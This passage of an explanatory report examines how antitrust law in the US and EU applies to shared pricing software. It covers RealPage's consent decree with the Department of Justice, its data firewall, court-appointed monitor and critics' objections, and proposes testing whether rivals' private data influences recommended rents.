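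Another 2016 ruling, *VM Remonts*, is even closer to the case of a pricing vendor. A Latvian company bidding to supply food to schools got help from an outside consultant, who secretly used its draft to prepare bids for two competitors. The court held that the company was liable only if it controlled the consultant, if it knew about the competitors' plan and meant to contribute to it, or if it could reasonably have foreseen the plan and accepted the risk. A hotel whose contract says the vendor pools data would find it harder to deny that it could foresee how the vendor would use the data.

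The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors say that firms can exchange information indirectly through a third party or a shared algorithm, and that a firm can't avoid liability by arguing that an algorithm chose its price. Exchanging current or future pricing plans can be unlawful even without proof of its effects. For older data, the Commission would usually have to examine the effects, and the firms could argue that the exchange produces benefits they couldn't achieve in a less restrictive way and that customers receive a fair share of those benefits.

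### Four hotels and one vendor

Suppose four hotels have 80% of the rooms in a town and use the same pricing vendor. Every three months, the vendor trains one model on all four hotels' past prices and bookings. The model then calculates each hotel's price from that hotel's own current bookings. The contracts disclose the pooled training, and there is no evidence that the hotels agreed on prices.

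| Law | Does it reach the hotels? | What would decide the case |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1 of the Sherman Act, information exchange | Possibly | Whether each hotel expected the others to share data, and whether the pooled training harmed competition |
| California's AB 325 | Probably not on these facts | Whether the exchange was itself an illegal restraint, or someone coerced a hotel to follow the prices |
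| New York's rent law | No, because it covers only housing | If these were apartment buildings with different managers, the pooled training would be enough |
| Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act, if passed | Yes | Whether the training data included competitors' nonpublic data |
| Article 101 | Possibly, and more easily than under US law | Whether the hotels knew about the pooling, and whether the model made their rivals' behaviour easier to predict |

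Keeping each hotel's data separate at runtime helps the hotels under Section 1 and Article 101, because one hotel's price can't respond to a competitor's current bookings. It would make no difference under New York's test or the federal bill, since both also cover how the software is trained.

In the earlier hotel example, the pooled records could lead the software to either the competitive price or the cartel price, depending on whether it learns how guests respond when one hotel raises its price or when all of them do. Which price it reaches could decide a case under the rule of reason, but under the New York test the same software would be unlawful for apartments either way.

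Suppose the vendor starts using all four hotels' current bookings at runtime. The US case becomes stronger because the data are recent and can directly change a rival's price. An EU authority would also have a better argument that the hotels had replaced competition with cooperation. But if the vendor hid the pooling from the hotels, it would be hard to show under US or EU law that they knowingly exchanged anything.

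### The argument over broad bans

The best argument for a broad ban is that it would cover harm a price-fixing case can't. A vendor can coordinate prices without telling its clients, and learning software can do it without anyone intending to. An investigator may need years of litigation to get the code, whereas New York's test requires only a basic understanding of what the software collects, analyses and recommends. Multifamily Dive reports James's argument that pricing algorithms can let landlords charge much more than they could in a competitive market.

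Supporters can also cite evidence that banning nonpublic data wouldn't be enough. Calder-Wang and Kim found signs of coordination among LRO's users too. If LRO used only public data, as its developer said, a ban like San Francisco's might not have changed those users' rents.

RealPage objects that New York has banned useful advice along with collusion. It quotes a sponsor of the law conceding that it "may" stop small landlords from asking ChatGPT to analyse rents they found online. A landlord with 12 apartments can't affect market rents much this way, and may just avoid leaving an apartment empty. Calder-Wang and Kim found lower rents among adopters in 2009, which suggests that tenants can benefit too, at least when demand falls.

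RealPage, which says it no longer uses competitors' nonpublic data to recommend rents, also argues that the state should enforce existing antitrust law instead. It notes that New York's attorney general investigated its software and closed the case without taking action. But closing an investigation doesn't show that the software was lawful, and existing law is a poor substitute if competitors are coordinating without a provable agreement.

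A ban on using competitors' recent, local, nonpublic data would be easier to justify than New York's law. Landlords could still use software that analyses their own records and public rents, and the ban would probably have a better chance in court because it more directly targets the harm the state wants to prevent. The results for LRO are a good reason to keep testing rents after such a ban, but they don't yet justify banning recommendations based on public data, because Calder-Wang and Kim couldn't see LRO's code or confirm which data it used.

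## Building a data firewall and checking that it holds

A ban on using competitors' nonpublic data has to cover every place where software could use it. A data firewall is a set of rules and technical barriers that stops one client's nonpublic data from influencing the prices a vendor recommends to that client's rivals. RealPage's consent decree with the Department of Justice, a court-approved settlement that the court can enforce, sets out a firewall in detail.

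The barriers below come from the US Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025), which the department and RealPage filed on 24 November 2025. A federal judge in North Carolina had approved the deal by 18 May 2026, when MLex published *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026). The article's summary calls the approval preliminary, but Dixon's *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (2026) reported the next day that the judge had signed off. RealPage had already agreed to follow the terms while the court considered them, with 180 days to make most of the changes.

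### Keeping rivals' data out of today's price

The most important barrier applies at runtime, when RealPage's software prices a building. The software may not use nonpublic data from other owners' properties. The Department of Justice wants each price to depend only on public data and the owner's own nonpublic data. The rule depends on who owns a building, so RealPage has to keep data from two buildings with different owners separate even if Greystar manages both. New York's law doesn't seem to require this.

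The decree defines nonpublic data broadly, to include signed rents, vacancies, lease end dates and the settings a landlord chooses in the software. Public data includes the asking rents and availability that a leasing office gives to anyone who reasonably appears to be a prospective renter. When the office gives the same figures to a RealPage surveyor, they count as public only if the general public can easily find them too.

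RealPage may no longer run telephone surveys to help set rents, or accept nonpublic data from them for that purpose, but it can keep using surveys from before October 2024. The Department allowed this to avoid disrupting parts of the software that it thought posed no threat to competition. The exception matters less each month as the figures go out of date.

The other exception is for surrogate data, which is data from another property used when a building doesn't have enough history. RealPage must first look for a comparable property with the same owner. If there isn't one, it may use data from another owner's property in a different metropolitan area, but only until the building has two years of its own data.

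RealPage also can't give two owners in the same metropolitan area the same surrogate, since shared surrogates can align prices. If it uses records from a Phoenix building as the surrogate for a new building in Denver, it has to use a different surrogate for a competing new building in Denver. The same restriction applies to the artificial demand curves that RealPage sometimes creates without real data.

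### What the models may learn from rivals

The rules for training are looser. RealPage may train its models on other owners' nonpublic data if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from an active lease. The second condition matters because a tenant may still be paying a rent agreed to 13 months ago.

If RealPage trains a model on a copy of its database that is at least 16 months old when the model goes into use, the decree treats every lease in that copy as inactive, so RealPage doesn't have to check each one. For example, a model that goes into use on 1 June 2027 can be trained on a copy from 1 February 2026. Any 12-month lease in that copy will have ended by then. A two-year lease signed in January 2026 will still be running, but RealPage may use it anyway. Such cases should be few, because only about 7% of leases last longer than 12 months, according to official figures cited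 by the Department.

Rivals' nonpublic rents are restricted further. Of AIRM's three models, only the one that predicts renewals after a landlord has approved an offer may be trained on them, because it needs renewal offers, which are never public. The other two may still be trained on older records of visits, applications and renewals. RealPage can't use rivals' nonpublic rents to calculate a market rent or to rank a building against its competitors.

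The models also can't learn how one city differs from another. AIRM's three existing models may distinguish between states, but any other model that learns from rivals' nonpublic data must treat the whole country as one area. The Department considers states large enough because they tend to be bigger than the largest local markets in its complaint. In at least one case, a statewide effect would cover only a single city, because the decree's definition of "States" includes the District of Columbia.

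These limits could push rents up, because they stop a vendor from learning from rivals' signed rents. In the earlier hotel example, prices rose towards the cartel level because each hotel's software ignored the other hotel's price. RealPage can reduce this risk by including advertised rents, which it may still use.

### Price limits and overrides

Some of RealPage's features favoured higher rents even without rivals' data, so the decree changes them too.

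| Feature | What the decree requires |
|---|---|
| Price floor and ceiling | Clients must be able to let recommendations fall below the floor by as much as they can exceed the ceiling |
| Governor | The same percentage limit on increases and decreases, which the client chooses |
| Target number of leases | No reductions, except to round to a whole number |
| Sold-out mode | Only the building's own data |
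| Auto-accept | Each client sets its own limits |
| Overrides | RealPage can't forbid, discourage or obstruct them, or reward clients for accepting its prices |

The peers of the two-bedroom apartment from earlier rent for between $1,700 and $2,200. If the landlord lets the software recommend rents up to 10% above that range ($2,420), it must also be able to recommend rents down to 10% below it ($1,530).

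Equal limits don't guarantee lower rents. A landlord can set both to zero, and the software will then never recommend less than $1,700. The floor may also rise, because RealPage now has to calculate the range from public data. If advertised rents are 3% higher than signed ones, a $1,700 floor becomes $1,751.

The decree also sets rules for RealPage's staff and user meetings. RealPage can't reward staff for getting clients to accept recommendations. Its pricing advisers can't pass on other owners' data, and they must confirm every year, under penalty of perjury, that they haven't. RealPage's antitrust compliance officer, or someone else with antitrust training, must attend its user meetings. If clients discuss pricing strategies, as they did in the May 2021 chat, the officer must send the government the participants' names and any record of the conversation within 30 days.

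### The monitor and the inspection of code

A court-appointed monitor checks whether RealPage complies. The Department of Justice chooses the monitor, subject to the court's approval, and RealPage pays. The monitor can interview employees, inspect the code and a plain-language description of it, and obtain documents on how the models learn and how the software calculates rents. RealPage can object to the monitor's actions only on the ground of malfeasance.

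The monitor serves for three years, which the Department can extend by up to 18 months. The decree lasts seven years, unless the Department decides after four that it is no longer necessary. If the decree runs the full seven years, RealPage would probably have no monitor for about the last two, even with the full extension, though the Department could still inspect the code during that time.

The monitor reports to the Department every year, but neither may publish the reports except in legal proceedings or where the law requires it. This protects RealPage's trade secrets, but it also means renters may never learn what the monitor found.

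To prove that RealPage broke the decree, the Department only has to show that a violation is more likely than not. It can also return to court within five years if it decides the decree hasn't fully repaired the harm to competition.

### Objections to the decree

The American Antitrust Institute (2026), which also supported the hotel guests in the Cendyn appeals, called the decree a step forward in theory but doubted that it would stop coordination. The decree limits only how RealPage uses its clients' nonpublic data, so RealPage can still collect that data every night.

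The clearest gap concerns data that landlords enter themselves. If a landlord finds out how many vacancies a rival expects and types the number into the software, the runtime ban doesn't apply, and the software may use it to price that landlord's building. The Institute fears that this exception could make the ban ineffective in a market with few large landlords. The decree does ban RealPage from using such entries for training, however old the data are, although the Institute thinks it allows this. RealPage also can't pass one landlord's entries to another. But the exception still contradicts the Department's explanation that each price will depend only on public data and the owner's own.

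The Institute also found an ambiguity in the runtime ban, which covers properties whose owner differs from the owner of a "Subject Property". If that term means only the building the software is currently pricing, the ban protects every other owner's data. If it means all the buildings the software prices, the ban protects only landlords who aren't clients, and RealPage could carry on much as before. The Institute thinks the first reading is probably right, and the Department's explanation clearly supports it, but RealPage has a reason to prefer the second. The Institute points out that the Department reached a settlement with Ticketmaster in 2010 and ten years later had to ask a court to clarify terms it considered unambiguous.

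The decree may also leave some landlords' data unprotected. It describes the protected data as belonging to owners of Subject Properties. Read literally, this could leave out a landlord who uses OneSite to manage a building but sets every rent by hand. A court would probably reject that reading, since the decree calls for an interpretation that restores competition.

A larger objection is that competitors can follow the same pricing rule without sharing any data. The Institute imagines RealPage recommending a 20% increase to every client in a city. Each landlord expects the others to get similar advice, so each feels safe raising rents by 10%.

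The hotel example suggests how this could happen. Two hotels that each sell 100 − 2p + P rooms charge $33.30 under competition. If both charge 10% more, each earns about $100 more a night. Either could then cut its price to about $34.20, but that would add only $12.50, or about half a percent of its profit. A manager might easily not notice the difference or not bother to act on it. The freedom to override prices is therefore weak protection against small, shared increases.

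The Institute's last concern is that RealPage can combine year-old private data with current, local public data, such as Zillow's monthly rent figures. It asks why RealPage would accept the limits on training if they made its forecasts worse. RealPage may have accepted them just to end the lawsuit. The Institute also notes that if the limits make forecasts worse, the software may be slower to detect weak demand, which would reduce the benefit that Calder-Wang and Kim found when adopters cut rents in 2009.

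After receiving eight comments on the decree, the US Department of Justice stood by it in its *Response to Public Comments* (2026). Perlman (2026) reports in *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* that the Department told the court the deal fully resolves its concerns. Govly's summary of the notice, *DOJ Antitrust Division Response on RealPage Antitrust Case and Software Restrictions* (2026), mentions clarifications of ambiguous terms.

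A clarification could settle what "Subject Property" means. It would be harder to use one to remove the exception for data that landlords enter, because the definition of protected data expressly excludes that data. The objection about shared pricing rules would be even harder to resolve that way, because the decree doesn't specify whose profit RealPage's software should maximise.

### The landlords' decrees

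The government has also settled with landlords that used the software, starting with Cortland in January 2025. Greystar, the largest landlord involved, manages over 820,000 units, according to Courthouse News. The US District Court for the Middle District of North Carolina entered Greystar's consent decree in March 2026 (*Final Judgment*, 2026). LivCor also agreed to pay nine states $7 million in a separate deal, which a judge approved in June (MLex, *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation*, 2026).

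Two more landlords, Willow Bridge and Pinnacle, agreed to proposed decrees later in 2026.

| | RealPage | Willow Bridge | Pinnacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filed | 24 November 2025 | 6 July 2026 | 4 September 2026 |
| Rivals' nonpublic data at runtime | Banned, with exceptions | Banned | Banned |
| Rivals' nonpublic data in training | Allowed if old enough | Banned, unless the software meets RealPage's terms | Banned in other companies' software |
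| Monitor | Three years, plus up to 18 months | Only after a violation, or if another vendor's software lacks a certificate | Same as Willow Bridge |
| Length | Seven years, or as few as four | Five years, or as few as three | Five years, or as few as three |

Willow Bridge manages over 240,000 units and has its own pricing software, RaMi. The US Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) bars RaMi from using other companies' nonpublic data of any age, even for training. It also bars Willow Bridge from training RaMi on rents or occupancy pooled from buildings it manages for different owners.

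This looks much stricter than RealPage's decree, but another paragraph lets Willow Bridge use any pricing software that meets that decree's terms. Willow Bridge could therefore keep using AIRM, with models trained on rivals' older data. The exception also overrides the paragraphs about Willow Bridge's own software, so it may relax the rules for RaMi too.

If Willow Bridge chooses a vendor other than RealPage, that vendor has to certify that its software meets one of the two standards. RealPage doesn't have to, presumably because it has its own decree and monitor. The Department of Justice describes a similar certificate for Pinnacle, with the same exception for RealPage.

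The landlords' decrees do more to close the gap in RealPage's decree. They bar Willow Bridge and Pinnacle from asking competitors for nonpublic data to set rents, and from using such data if competitors volunteer it, whether by telephone, text message or shared spreadsheet. A Willow Bridge manager who typed a rival's expected vacancies into AIRM would break Willow Bridge's decree, even though RealPage's software could accept the figure. Landlords without a decree do not face this restriction, although exchanging such data might still violate the Sherman Act.

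Both decrees also forbid agreements with competing landlords to use a particular product, because the Department of Justice wants to reduce the risk that competitors will choose the same software together. These decrees therefore partly address coordination among the landlords themselves (the rim), whereas most of RealPage's decree addresses the vendor (the hub).

Agri Stats, which also settled with the Department in 2026, needs a different kind of firewall. It gives meat processors reports rather than recommended prices, and the managers who read them decide what to charge, so keeping data out of an algorithm wouldn't help. An effective rule has to limit how recent and detailed the reports are, or let buyers see them too.

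### Testing whether rivals' private data moves a price

A monitor can read RealPage's code but could easily miss one of the routes data can take through a large program. A more direct test is to keep everything about one building the same, change only its rivals' private data, and see whether its price changes. Computer security researchers call the property being tested noninterference. The decree doesn't mention such a test, or expressly give the monitor a working copy of the software, but the monitor's general powers should be broad enough to arrange both.

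1. Choose a building and freeze its records and settings, the public data, the date and the software version.
2. Run the software twice without changing anything. If the prices differ, part of the calculation is random, and the tester has to fix the random numbers as well.
3. Change the building's own vacancies. If the price doesn't move, the test copy probably isn't working properly.
4. Change one type of private data about rivals at a time, by a large amount and in both directions. Leave the rivals' advertised rents alone.
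5. Record the price of every unit and lease length, as well as the price of the floor plan.

The table shows invented results for a two-bedroom floor plan in Building A, and for one of its units.

| What the tester changes | Floor plan price | Unit price |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1,900 | $1,935 |
| Nothing, second run | $1,900 | $1,935 |
| Building A's vacancies rise from four to nine | $1,862 | $1,897 |
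| Rivals' signed rents rise by 10% | $1,900 | $1,935 |
| Rivals' expiring leases double | $1,900 | $1,958 |
| Rivals' advertised rents rise by 10% | $1,925 | $1,960 |

The floor plan price passes, but doubling the rivals' expiring leases adds $23 to the unit price. Something like the old market seasonality setting is still in effect, and testing only floor plan prices would have missed it. The last row isn't a violation, because advertised rents are public, but it shows why the tester has to hold those rents fixed when changing private data.

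Testing one building isn't enough, because a leak may appear only in unusual conditions, such as when a floor plan has sold out. If a leak affects one price in 100, a test of 300 randomly chosen prices has about a 95% chance of finding it. For the same chance of finding a leak that affects one price in 1,000, the tester needs about 3,000 prices. It helps to include cases in which each special rule is active, and to run the same test on the version of the software from before the settlement, which should fail it.

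### Repeating the test after retraining

A finished model can pass the runtime test even if it was trained on data that the decree bans. To check for this, the tester has to change the rivals' records, retrain the model, and price Building A again. These results are also invented.

| Rivals' records that the tester changes before retraining | Building A's price |
|---|---|
| None | $1,900 |
| Rents signed in the past 12 months, up 10% | $1,900 |
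| 5,000 old renewal offers from elsewhere in the state, up 10% | $1,906 |
| 5,000 old renewal offers from Building A's metropolitan area, up 10% | $1,918 |

Rents from the past 12 months shouldn't enter training, so changing them shouldn't affect the output. If the tester uses the same random numbers each time, even a $1 difference in the output needs an explanation. The decree allows one of the models to learn from old renewal offers, so a $6 difference after changing those offers is not a violation.

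The $18 change is suspicious because the models aren't supposed to learn about any area smaller than a state, yet local records moved the price three times as much as the same number of records from elsewhere. An innocent explanation is possible. Buildings in the same city may be similar in age or size, which could make their records more relevant to Building A regardless of location. The tester should repeat the comparison with similar buildings from both areas, and retrain several times with different random seeds to see how much the price varies by chance.

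This part of the test requires the vendor's training data and a lot of computing time. But AIRM's models have been retrained only three or four times a year, so a monitor could require the test before each new version goes into use.

### What the test misses

Rivals' private data can still influence a system that passes, because today's signed rents become legal training data after 12 to 16 months. Old rents can still be informative when public data show how rents have changed since. If a rival signed a lease for $2,000 16 months ago and a public index shows that local rents have risen by 4% since then, a good estimate of the current rent is $2,080. The decree forbids RealPage from using old private rents to calculate a market rent like this, but the renewal model might learn some of the same information.

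The test can't detect alignment through public data either, because the tester holds those data fixed. The Australian batteries could have passed the test even though their bids became more closely aligned after the market operator published more information. The definition of public data can also be broad. Under Willow Bridge's decree, a subscription fee alone doesn't make data nonpublic.

A shared pricing rule would pass this test. Suppose a vendor tells each hotel in a town to charge $40 when that hotel's bookings are weak and $60 when they are strong. These are the cartel prices from the earlier example, but the software needs no data from any other hotel to recommend them. Changing the rivals' private bookings would therefore not change a hotel's recommended price.

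The tester also holds each building's settings fixed, so the test does not cover how people chose them. An adviser who has seen several landlords' data could set the same high price floor for all of them. To detect this, the monitor would have to compare settings across clients and read the adviser's messages.

### Regulating the algorithm's goal or watching rents

A stricter firewall would ban rivals' private data from training altogether, as the main rule for RaMi does. The ban would be easier to check, because any change in price after retraining would be a violation and nobody would have to separate permitted from forbidden influence. However, it would favour large landlords, because an owner of 50,000 apartments can train a model on its own leases and an owner of 200 probably can't. The ban also wouldn't stop the two hotel prices in the example above.

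A court could address a shared pricing rule by regulating the algorithm's goal. It could require the vendor to recommend the price it predicts will earn each client the most, taking rivals' public prices as given. Suppose all the hotels charge $60 on a busy night, and each faces demand of 120 − 2p + P, where p is its own price and P is its rivals' price. The most profitable price for a single hotel is then $45. If every hotel moves to $45, the next recommendation is $41.25, then about $40.30, and the price soon settles at the competitive level of $40.

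This rule depends on a sound estimate of demand. If the hotels have always changed their prices together, the software can again mistake the cartel price for the most profitable one, and the vendor could recommend it without breaking the rule. A monitor would therefore have to check the demand estimate using price changes that each hotel made independently, much as a regret test requires.

Both approaches need access to the vendor's software. The American Antitrust Institute also wants the Department to keep monitoring rents in the markets named in the complaint, and to reopen the decree if rents stay above the competitive level. The adoption-rate test could help, because if RealPage's use of private data had been holding rents up, rents should fall most where adoption is highest.

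RealPage had the same 180-day deadline for the data limits, the price floors and the new rules on overrides, so if rents fall, it will be hard to tell which change caused it. RealPage also says it had stopped using rivals' nonpublic data before the settlement, so the monitor would need dated versions of the software to see when each change took effect.
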